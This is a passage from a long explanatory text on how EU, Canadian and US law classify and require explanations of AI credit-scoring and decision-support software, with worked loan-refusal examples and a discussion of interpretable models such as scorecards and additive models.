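The borderline cases in the draft show how difficult the test is to apply. Two of them are chatbots for officials who decide on public benefits. One answers factual questions, such as how old the applicant is, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the particular application and is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. This seems reasonable, because the legal answer may settle the case.

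The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption is less convincing, since people use summaries mostly to avoid reading the full text, and a summary that omits one diagnosis could easily change the result. The exemption also gives human review more weight than the general rule suggests. The draft responds that human involvement can help to show that the software's task is limited, although adding a reviewer can't make a substantial task limited.

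Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, and they don't have to show separately that the system is safe. They must write down the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people, and they must register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified the registration form but kept both duties, because the European Parliament and Council considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

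### When profiling cancels an exemption

An exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The default model has all three elements, since it processes an applicant's debts and missed payments to predict whether they will repay. A model that scores individuals therefore cannot be exempted on the grounds that its work is preparatory or procedural.

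Using personal data to group people, for example by age or height, isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from the groups about what the people are like or will do. But a system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the applicant. The draft gives the example of software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Checking for inconsistencies could be exempt, but profiling the recruiters makes the system high-risk. A lender's software for finding inconsistent refusals would also be high-risk if it rated the loan officers in the same way.

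### Five uses of the lender's technology

Applying these rules to five things the lender might do with its technology gives the following results.

| Use | Class | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individuals for personal loans | High-risk | Annex III lists it, and profiling rules out an exemption |
| Scoring companies | Not high-risk | The credit entry covers only natural persons |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not high-risk | The credit entry makes an exception for it |
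| Sorting application forms by type of loan | Not high-risk | It is a narrow procedural task, if the entry covers it at all |
| Ranking applicants for a loan officer | High-risk | A ranking can be a credit score, and the officer doesn't change the class |

The model that scores companies stays outside the high-risk class only if its provider intends it for companies alone. This condition is difficult to apply to small businesses. The European Commission states that sole traders are natural persons, even in their commercial activity, but it also gives the example of an unincorporated business whose owner is not being evaluated as a natural person if the system uses only business data. Many self-employed plumbers keep one bank account for everything, so it isn't clear whether a system that reads their statements would be high-risk. The draft also excludes credit checks on the owner of an incorporated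 company who is backing the company's loan. Her personal missed payments could lead to a refusal, but the model still wouldn't be high-risk because the company is the main beneficiary of the loan.

The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Software that spots forged payslips is a typical example. It stays outside the credit entry even if the lender later uses its output in a credit assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that linked systems count as one. Fraud software often profiles people, but this doesn't affect the exception. Profiling cancels the four exemptions for systems on the list, and the exception keeps fraud detection off the list. Anti-money-laundering software doesn't benefit from the fraud exception, but it is outside the credit entry anyway unless it is also meant for assessing credit.

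The fraud exception also depends on who uses the system. If a public authority uses AI to flag sickness benefit claims that may be fraudulent, the system is high-risk, because a flag can delay a claim or lead to a refusal. A bank's fraud flag can delay a loan in much the same way, but the Act makes a fraud exception for credit and none for public benefits. This difference is hard to justify by the harm to the person flagged.

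The form sorter would send mortgage applications to one team and car loans to another. Software that classifies incoming documents is an example of a narrow procedural task in the explanatory part of the Act. The sorter would lose the exemption for such tasks if it also separated out doubtful applications, or if the firm sold it as an inseparable part of the scoring model.

It is less clear whether the sorter needs an exemption, since sorting forms isn't obviously evaluating anyone's creditworthiness. The draft is little help because, for public benefits, it treats software that recommends who should assess an application as outside the list, but software that translates applications as on the list and exempt. The answer matters to the provider because it must document and register an exempt system, while Article 6 requires neither for a system outside the list. A cautious firm would register,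 but a firm that wanted to stay out of a public database could argue that its sorter was never on the list, and the authorities would have no entry to check.

*Ranking* applicants for an officer produces a form of credit score under the draft, and each place in the ranking is an evaluation of a specific applicant. The ranking can do more than prepare for her decision. If she starts from the top of the list and runs out of money to lend halfway down, the ranking has determined the outcome, even if she read every file she got to.

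The lender could also use a tool that helps applicants complete the form and tells them how particular answers may affect their chances. The draft places such a tool outside the class, provided that it plays no part in the assessment. The distinction is a fine one, because the tool needs some estimate of how the scoring model will respond in order to give useful feedback. If the tool wrongly discourages someone, that person may never apply, and there will then be no refusal to explain or review.

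### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, before they start using a system to make or support administrative decisions. The result sets the level of the department's duties. The directive doesn't apply to private lenders, so suppose that a federal department uses the default model to decide on publicly funded loans.

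The questionnaire covers the project, the algorithm, the kind of decision, its effects on people, and the data. The points for each answer add up to the raw impact score. The score is higher if the algorithm is difficult to explain, for example, or if the effects of a decision are hard to reverse. Further questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for these measures, it may deduct 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

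The level then determines several duties, including how much the department must explain and who must review the system. In the 2019 text, these duties increase with the level as follows.

| Impact level | Score | Explanation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | General explanation of common results, for example on a website | None |
| II | 26–50% | Reasons for a refusal, on request | One expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
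| III | 51–75% | Reasons with every refusal | As for level II |
| IV | 76–100% | As for level III | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |

Canada has revised the directive since then but has kept the four levels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the department's answers add up to 110 points out of a maximum of 200. That score of 55% puts the model at level III, and every refused applicant gets reasons with the refusal letter. If the department has also earned 80% of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15% of 110, leaving 93.5 points, or about 47%. The model is then at level II, and refused applicants get reasons only if they ask.

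Rewarding a department for testing its data makes sense, but the applicant who was refused a loan still needs reasons, because the missed payments on her file may belong to someone else. Reducing peer review would be easier to defend than reducing explanations, because the department has already done some of the checking.

### The mistakes each design invites

The EU's list makes a system's class fairly predictable for its provider. Two firms selling the same model for the same purpose should reach the same class, and they can do so before they know who their customers will be. The drawback is that the class changes abruptly at the edges of the list. The bank's fraud detector is outside the high-risk class, even though a customer may find its decision serious if a blocked card leaves her unable to pay for a hotel room at midnight.

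The list can also include uses that do little harm. A lender might use its model only to approve low-risk applicants quickly, and have officers assess everyone else without seeing its prediction. The model would never cause a refusal directly, but it would still evaluate people's creditworthiness and profile them, so it would be high-risk. The provider has no separate test under which it could argue that the risk is low.

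A list also gives providers a reason to change how they describe a system instead of changing the system itself. The firm with the misleading brochure can remove the picture of the loan officer, market the tool for portfolio analysis, and sell the same software. This may be an improvement, but only if customers follow the new instructions.

The questionnaire deals better with uses that nobody thought to list, because it asks about effects and applies to any federal system within the directive's scope. It can also distinguish degrees of risk. Its main weakness is that it adds up scores that may not be comparable, so a system could have one very severe effect, score low on everything else, and receive a moderate total. The points for each answer and the 50% boundary between levels II and III are policy choices, and a department that scores 51% has an incentive to change its answers to reach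 the lower level.

Both systems rely on self-assessment. Canada requires departments to publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute particular answers, but in the EU, a provider that decides its system isn't on the list doesn't have to publish that conclusion.

A list suits providers, who need to know what to build before they have customers, while a questionnaire can draw on what deployers know about their applicants and the consequences of a refusal. The EU requires something similar to a questionnaire from certain deployers of Annex III systems, who must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until January 2027. However, the assessment comes after classification, and a reassuring result doesn't take the system out of the high-risk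 class.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Before it was amended, the Act set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It has applied since 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* gives 29 May as the date the Council and Parliament adopted it. That is probably a mistake, since EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

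The European Parliament and Council say the original timetable ran into difficulties mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready and member states were late in setting up the authorities and procedures for supervising and assessing those systems. These delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

The standards turn general requirements into things an engineer can check. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for this purpose, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Without one, the provider has to show that its system complies. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard,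 on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

The standards process has drawn complaints about its openness as well as its pace. In late November the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the work on standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because a standard can settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as how much testing is enough.

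A provider can classify its system now despite the delay, because the class depends on the system's purpose, not on the standards. The firm that sells the default model can already be fairly sure that the model is high-risk. But an applicant whom the lender refuses before December 2027 can't rely on the high-risk rules, and some later applicants may not be able to either. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model outside the new rules as long as it left the model unchanged, which discourages the improvements the law is meant to bring about.

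## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

If the lender refuses an EU applicant before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the applicant may still be able to demand an explanation under data protection law, which gives people that right however the Act classifies the software. An applicant in Ohio has a different, decades-older right under US credit law. The loan officer needs different information than the applicants do, because she has to decide whether to follow the model.

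### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". It used to be unclear whether these articles applied when one company computed a score and another used it to refuse people.

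The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but it wouldn't disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

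Under SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would have owed her none because only the lender had made a decision, and the lender couldn't give one because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU avoided this result by holding that the score can itself be the automated decision. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay, and that the processing was solely automated because software computed the score from personal data. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse almost all applicants whose scores are too low.

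The scoring is still automated when a bank employee reads the score. Her involvement takes it outside Article 22 only if her judgement has enough influence that the score no longer largely determines the outcome.

If a score is an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human involved, give their point of view and contest the decision.

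The lender in the running example operates the model itself, and a loan officer is supposed to review every refusal. No agency is withholding information from the lender, so one of the CJEU's reasons for reading Article 22 broadly doesn't apply. But the court's definition of a decision doesn't depend on how many companies are involved. If the officers spend a minute on each file and confirm 99 of every 100 refusals, the 20% prediction largely determines the result, and there is a good case that Article 22 applies. If they read the files carefully and overturn 30 of every 100 refusals, the case is much weaker. The CJEU set no threshold. A lender that doesn't record how often its officers overrule the model will find it hard to show that they make the decisions.

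### What a scoring company has to disclose

SCHUFA established who owes the explanation, and a second credit-scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with what it must contain. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) gives the facts. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or adequate reasons for withholding it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

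The CJEU answered that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court as also requiring the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking and financial law, notes that the Court linked the explanation to the person's ability to challenge the decision.

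The words "actually applied" rule out a leaflet about how credit scoring works in general. They also seem to require that the explanation be faithful to how the decision was made. A lender whose letter gives the wrong main reason has described a procedure it didn't apply, and may have broken the law even if it believed the letter was correct.

Disclosing the algorithm isn't enough either, because the CJEU doesn't consider that a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF adds that a detailed description of every step of the process would fail for the same reason. To see why, suppose that the applicant's debts equal 42% of her yearly income, that the lender has counted three missed payments, and that she has four years of credit history. Suppose also that the model is the following formula, with invented weights, where *p* is the probability of default:

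log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −5.28 + 0.07 × debt ratio in % + 0.45 × missed payments − 0.1 × years of history

For this applicant, the right-hand side is −1.39, so *p* = 20%. The formula describes the model completely and exactly, but most applicants could not use it. Few would know that they have to undo a logarithm to find out how much a missed payment counted against them.

The lender could instead tell her what would have changed the result. With one missed payment instead of three, the model would have predicted about 9%. With a debt ratio of 30%, it would have predicted just under 10%. The lender would have approved her in either case. The CJEU said that giving this kind of information could be one appropriate way to explain a decision, but didn't make it compulsory. Such information is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

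A counterfactual may not be enough by itself. An applicant who received only the true statement about the debt ratio wouldn't learn that the lender had counted missed payments, so she couldn't discover that two of them belonged to a stranger. The lender also chooses which counterfactual to give. It could truthfully write that she would have qualified with about 12 years of credit history, which would be almost useless to her. The Court's requirement that she can tell which data the company used, and how, is therefore the more important one.

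SCHUFA had relied on trade secrecy to withhold its weightings, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment makes this harder. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's protected data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at risk, as a provision in Austria's data protection act did.

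This seems a fair compromise in principle, since competitors don't get the company's formula and the company doesn't decide its own case. But it demands a lot of effort from the person. Few people would litigate, as CK did, over a contract worth €10 a month. A lender that buys its model also needs the software firm to supply whatever an authority might ask for, and would be wise to include this in their contract.

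### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only if the decision is solely automated, even on the CJEU's broad reading. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it had an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is her own view of the impact, she wouldn't have to prove that the lender discriminated against her before asking why it refused her.

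The right to an explanation depends on how the provider classified the system. If the lender refuses her a premium credit card, or its fraud detector blocks her account, Article 86 does not entitle her to an explanation, because neither use is high-risk. Nor does it cover systems that fall under one of the four exemptions, such as software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official.

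The loan applicant can ask the lender, as the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Another provision, Article 26(11), requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Without that notice, an applicant might not know to ask for an explanation.

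BEUC interprets the right broadly. It argues that "meaningful" should mean what it does in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and that the explanation must let consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. On this view, the lender might have to disclose that nobody effectively supervised the system, that its training data were biased, or that nobody validated it properly. BEUC also wants the Commission's guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to require any deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to refuse with reasons within a short deadline.

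The wording also supports a narrower reading. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of one decision, and it doesn't mention training data, validation or compliance with the rest of the Act. It gives a right to *obtain* an explanation, which suggests the person has to ask. The duty also falls on the deployer, and a lender that bought its model may not know whether the training data were biased. On this reading, two or three accurate sentences about the model and the loan officer would be enough.

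BEUC is probably right about the standard of clarity, since the two laws use the same word for a similar purpose. Its longer list of what an explanation should contain is harder to derive from the text, except for human oversight, because a lender can hardly describe the system's role truthfully without saying whether anyone reviewed the output. The other items suit an auditor better, who can examine the training data directly.

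EU or national law can also restrict the right in Article 86, which applies "only to the extent that" other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply if the GDPR explanation does. The phrase might also allow a division, with the GDPR covering the logic of the score and Article 86 adding the system's role in the procedure. On BEUC's interpretation, the broad reading of GDPR Article 22 in SCHUFA narrows Article 86. A loan applicant would rely on the GDPR if the loan officer merely confirms the model's prediction, and on Article 86 if the officer really makes the decision.

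For ordinary loans, Article 86 also overlaps with the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even alongside human judgment, the directive entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing, and to a review by a person. Article 86 may therefore add little for most borrowers, but considerably more for someone who has lost a job or a benefit after a human decision that relied on a model.

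It isn't certain when people can start using Article 86, but 2 December 2027 is the safer assumption. The article requires a *high-risk* system, and the rule that makes systems listed in Annex III high-risk doesn't apply to them until that date. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed the classification rules and the duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no date of its own, so one could argue that the right already exists, because anyone can check whether Annex III lists credit scoring. Even after that date, an applicant may have no right under Article 86 if the lender uses an old model that it hasn't significantly changed, because the exemption for such systems covers the whole regulation.

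### The principal reasons for a US refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give reasons for a refusal. When a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, it must notify the applicant in writing, as Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) explains. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to do so. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

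According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, it is expressly insufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official interpretations add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. This last rule is the largest difference from EU law, under which she must be able to understand how the company used her data.

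The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) explains that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. They can't excuse themselves because their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) covers the bureau's sample forms, which have a checklist of common reasons. A lender can't tick the nearest box if it doesn't accurately and specifically identify the real reason.

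The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting director, Russell Vought, explained that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and would cut its enforcement to what statutes require. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretations, and that the notice didn't criticise the reasoning of any particular circular. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less reason to expect the CFPB to check them.

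The CFPB has reportedly since restored its position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, telling lenders that complex or uninterpretable models don't excuse them from giving specific reasons. But in late May, the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page listed rules from 22 April and 1 May 2026 among its recent actions, and no such circular. The circular was also missing from the CFPB's *Recent updates* and its newsroom in early December, although these pages may not include every circular.

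There are other reasons to doubt the 2026 circular. The 2025 notice also withdrew the document that had set up the system of circulars, and a new circular stressing lenders' duties would fit badly with the bureau's policy on guidance. Liput's description closely resembles Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. It would be unwise to rely on the 2026 circular without the bureau's own copy. The circular matters little here, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

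In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (liability for a practice that disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate). This change affects applicants who suspect discrimination. If courts agree with the bureau, an auditor's finding that a lender refuses 40% of one ethnic group and 20% of another wouldn't by itself establish a breach of ECOA.

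In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026). The article adds that a refused applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If the lender bought it from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her see the agency's file and dispute errors in it.

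Regulation B gives lenders some freedom in how they identify the principal reasons for a decision, which is much harder for some models than for others. The CFPB named no method for machine learning models, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that CFPB examiners would look for evidence that lenders had tested and validated their methods. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that examiners found car-loan companies that had never validated whether their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

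### What the loan officer needs

The AI Act treats the officer's need for information separately from the applicant's. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The officer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Like the other requirements for Annex III systems, these apply from 2 December 2027.

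Whether the officer must also get an explanation of each output is disputed. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, concluded that the draft law neither required explainable AI techniques nor banned black boxes. Several phrases in the final text support this reading. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. Article 14 mentions the "available" interpretation tools but doesn't require the provider to build any. An officer can also interpret "20%" in one sense without knowing the reasons for it, if the instructions tell her that about 20 in 100 such applicants default.

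The opposing argument is that the officer can't sensibly overrule the prediction for this applicant if she knows only how the model performs on average. If the screen shows that three missed payments raised the prediction, she can compare them with the bank statements and may notice the mistake. Without that information she would have to assess the whole application again, which the lender presumably bought the model to avoid.

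On the wording alone, the case against a general duty is stronger. A provider could meet Articles 13 and 14 with good instructions, honestly reported error rates and an interpretable display, at least for some uses. But lenders also have duties to applicants. A lender whose software gives it only "20%" can't describe how it used the applicant's data, as the GDPR requires when the score decides the outcome. It would also struggle to state the main elements of the decision under Article 86. The lender therefore has to demand explanations of individual outputs from its supplier, even if Article 13 doesn't require them. Whether these explanations would improve the officer's decisions is a separate, empirical question.

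### Software that a doctor can check

US medical law uses explanation as a condition for escaping regulation. Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
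2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

The AI in the Swedish mammography trial would not qualify, however well it explained its output, because it analyses images. Software that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's recorded allergies and test results could qualify if it shows the doctor those results and the guideline it follows, so that she can reach the same recommendation herself or see why it is wrong.

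The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains the fourth condition. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs it needs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it is based on, and give the results of validation. The doctor should also be able to see the relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unusual. The FDA thinks a doctor doesn't have time to review the basis of advice in an emergency, so a warning that a patient may be about to go into septic shock would remain a device function even if it came with a full list of reasons.

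The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This approach gives companies a strong commercial reason to make their software checkable without banning opaque software, which can still go through device regulation. But the condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, so the software would still qualify even if a tired doctor accepted the recommended antibiotic without opening the guideline. The exclusion also concerns only the professional. It gives the patient no right to know that software was used in her treatment or why it recommended one drug over another.

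### Three notices for the refused applicant

The notices below reuse the invented figures above. The first is for a case where the model's prediction effectively decided the outcome and the applicant has asked for an explanation under the GDPR.

> We refused your loan application because a computer model estimated a 20% chance that you would not repay. We approve applications only if the estimate is below 10%. The model used three facts about you: your debts equal 42% of your yearly income, you missed three payments, and you have four years of credit history. Higher debts and missed payments raise the estimate, and a longer history lowers it. Your missed payments had the largest effect. If you had missed one payment instead of three, the estimate would have been about 9% and we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, tell us your side and contest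 the result.

Under Article 86, suppose that the loan officer read the whole file and made the decision herself.

> We used an AI system to help us decide on your application. It estimated a 20% chance that you would not repay, which is above our usual limit of 10%. A loan officer, who can approve applications above that limit, reviewed your file and refused your application. The main elements of her decision were the system's estimate, your missed payments, and your debts relative to your income.

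An Ohio lender could send the following under Regulation B.

> We are unable to approve your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Number of missed payments on your existing loans
> 2. Level of debt in relation to your income

The Ohio lender must add its name and address, a short statement that federal law prohibits credit discrimination, and the name of the agency that supervises it. If it used a credit report, it must also give her any credit score it used and the details of the agency that supplied the report.

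| | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The automated result largely determines the decision | A high-risk system's output contributes to the decision | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI |
| How she gets the reasons | On request | On request | With the refusal, or on request |
| Her data | Which data the model used, and how | The main elements of the decision | The factors behind the principal reasons |
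| What would have changed the result | Appropriate, but not always required | Not mentioned | Not required |
| The officer's role | Relevant mainly to whether the right applies | Part of the system's role in the procedure | Not required |
| Usable in December 2026 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

If two of the three missed payments belong to a stranger, the GDPR notice is the most useful, because the applicant can see from it that the count is wrong and that correcting it would have got her the loan. The Regulation B notice identifies the right subject but omits the number. Unless she orders her credit report and finds the other two payments, she may assume that the lender objected to the one she did miss. The Article 86 notice as written also omits the number, though a lender that accepted BEUC's reading would probably have to include it. She does learn from the Article 86 notice that someone had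 the chance to check the file, which gives her a specific question to ask.

The Regulation B notice reaches people who would never think to ask for an explanation. It also doesn't depend on how much the officer relied on the model, which an applicant can't observe and the lender may prefer not to examine. An EU lender could get the same benefits by sending the first notice with every refusal and adding a sentence about the officer.

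To write any of the three notices, the lender must know that missed payments mattered more than debt. With the formula above, it can work this out by comparing the applicant with a typical approved borrower. If she has three more missed payments than that borrower and a debt ratio 12 points higher, the missed payments add 1.35 to the right-hand side and the debts add 0.84. A lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees has no simple formula like this for calculating what each factor contributed.

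## Choosing between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation

A lender that wants to explain the decisions of a model with hundreds of decision trees can replace it with a model that people can read, or keep it and use a separate program to work out reasons afterwards. The readable model may predict defaults less accurately, while the separate program may give the applicant reasons that don't match what the trees computed.

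### Scorecards and additive models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a scorecard that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. For example, it adds one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being between 18 and 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests would usually score 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk, while a score of 0 corresponds to a 26.9% risk.

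An algorithm chose the facts and points on this card from data, although a committee could have written it. Such algorithms look for the model that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each extra item. If the penalty is 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds an item only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best card is a hard computing problem. Rudin reports that the usual shortcut, rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model, tends to give inaccurate scorecards.

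An *additive model* uses curves instead of points. For the lender it would have the following form, where *p* is the probability of default, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that the algorithm estimates from past loans:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(debt ratio) + *f*₂(missed payments) + *f*₃(years of history)

If all three curves are straight lines, the model is the lender's earlier formula with fixed weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scorecards are also a special case of additive models. Curves let the model capture, for example, that debt hardly matters below 25% of income and matters a great deal above 40%. The lender can print the three curves on one page, and a clerk can read off the applicant's three values and add them up.

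Additive models get harder to read as they grow. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes them as highly interpretable only when they are simple enough, and a lender's model with 600 inputs would have 600 curves. A purely additive model also can't capture cases where the effect of one input depends on another, such as a short credit history that is harmless when debts are low but alarming when they are high. Explainable boosting machines, a popular type of additive model, can include terms for some pairs of inputs, but these terms make the graphs harder to follow.

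### The asthma patients

Reading a model can reveal that it has learned a pattern that is true of the data but dangerous to act on. Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of dying to be treated at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A model that learned this pattern would score well on past records, but a hospital that relied on its predictions would send some of its most vulnerable patients home.

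Researchers had already noticed the pattern in the 1990s in a rule-based model of the same data. Their neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built an additive model with a separate term for asthma, so doctors could see the problem and correct the term. The model also showed a similar pattern for patients with a history of chest pain.

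A post-hoc method could probably have shown that asthma also lowered the neural network's predictions. The additive model was easier to correct, because doctors could change one term and know exactly how every prediction would change. With the network, the researchers would have had to remove the asthma input and retrain, and the network might then have inferred asthma from other facts about the patient. In either case, someone with medical knowledge had to review the result, because the graph alone doesn't show whether a condition is protective or well treated.

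### LIME and SHAP

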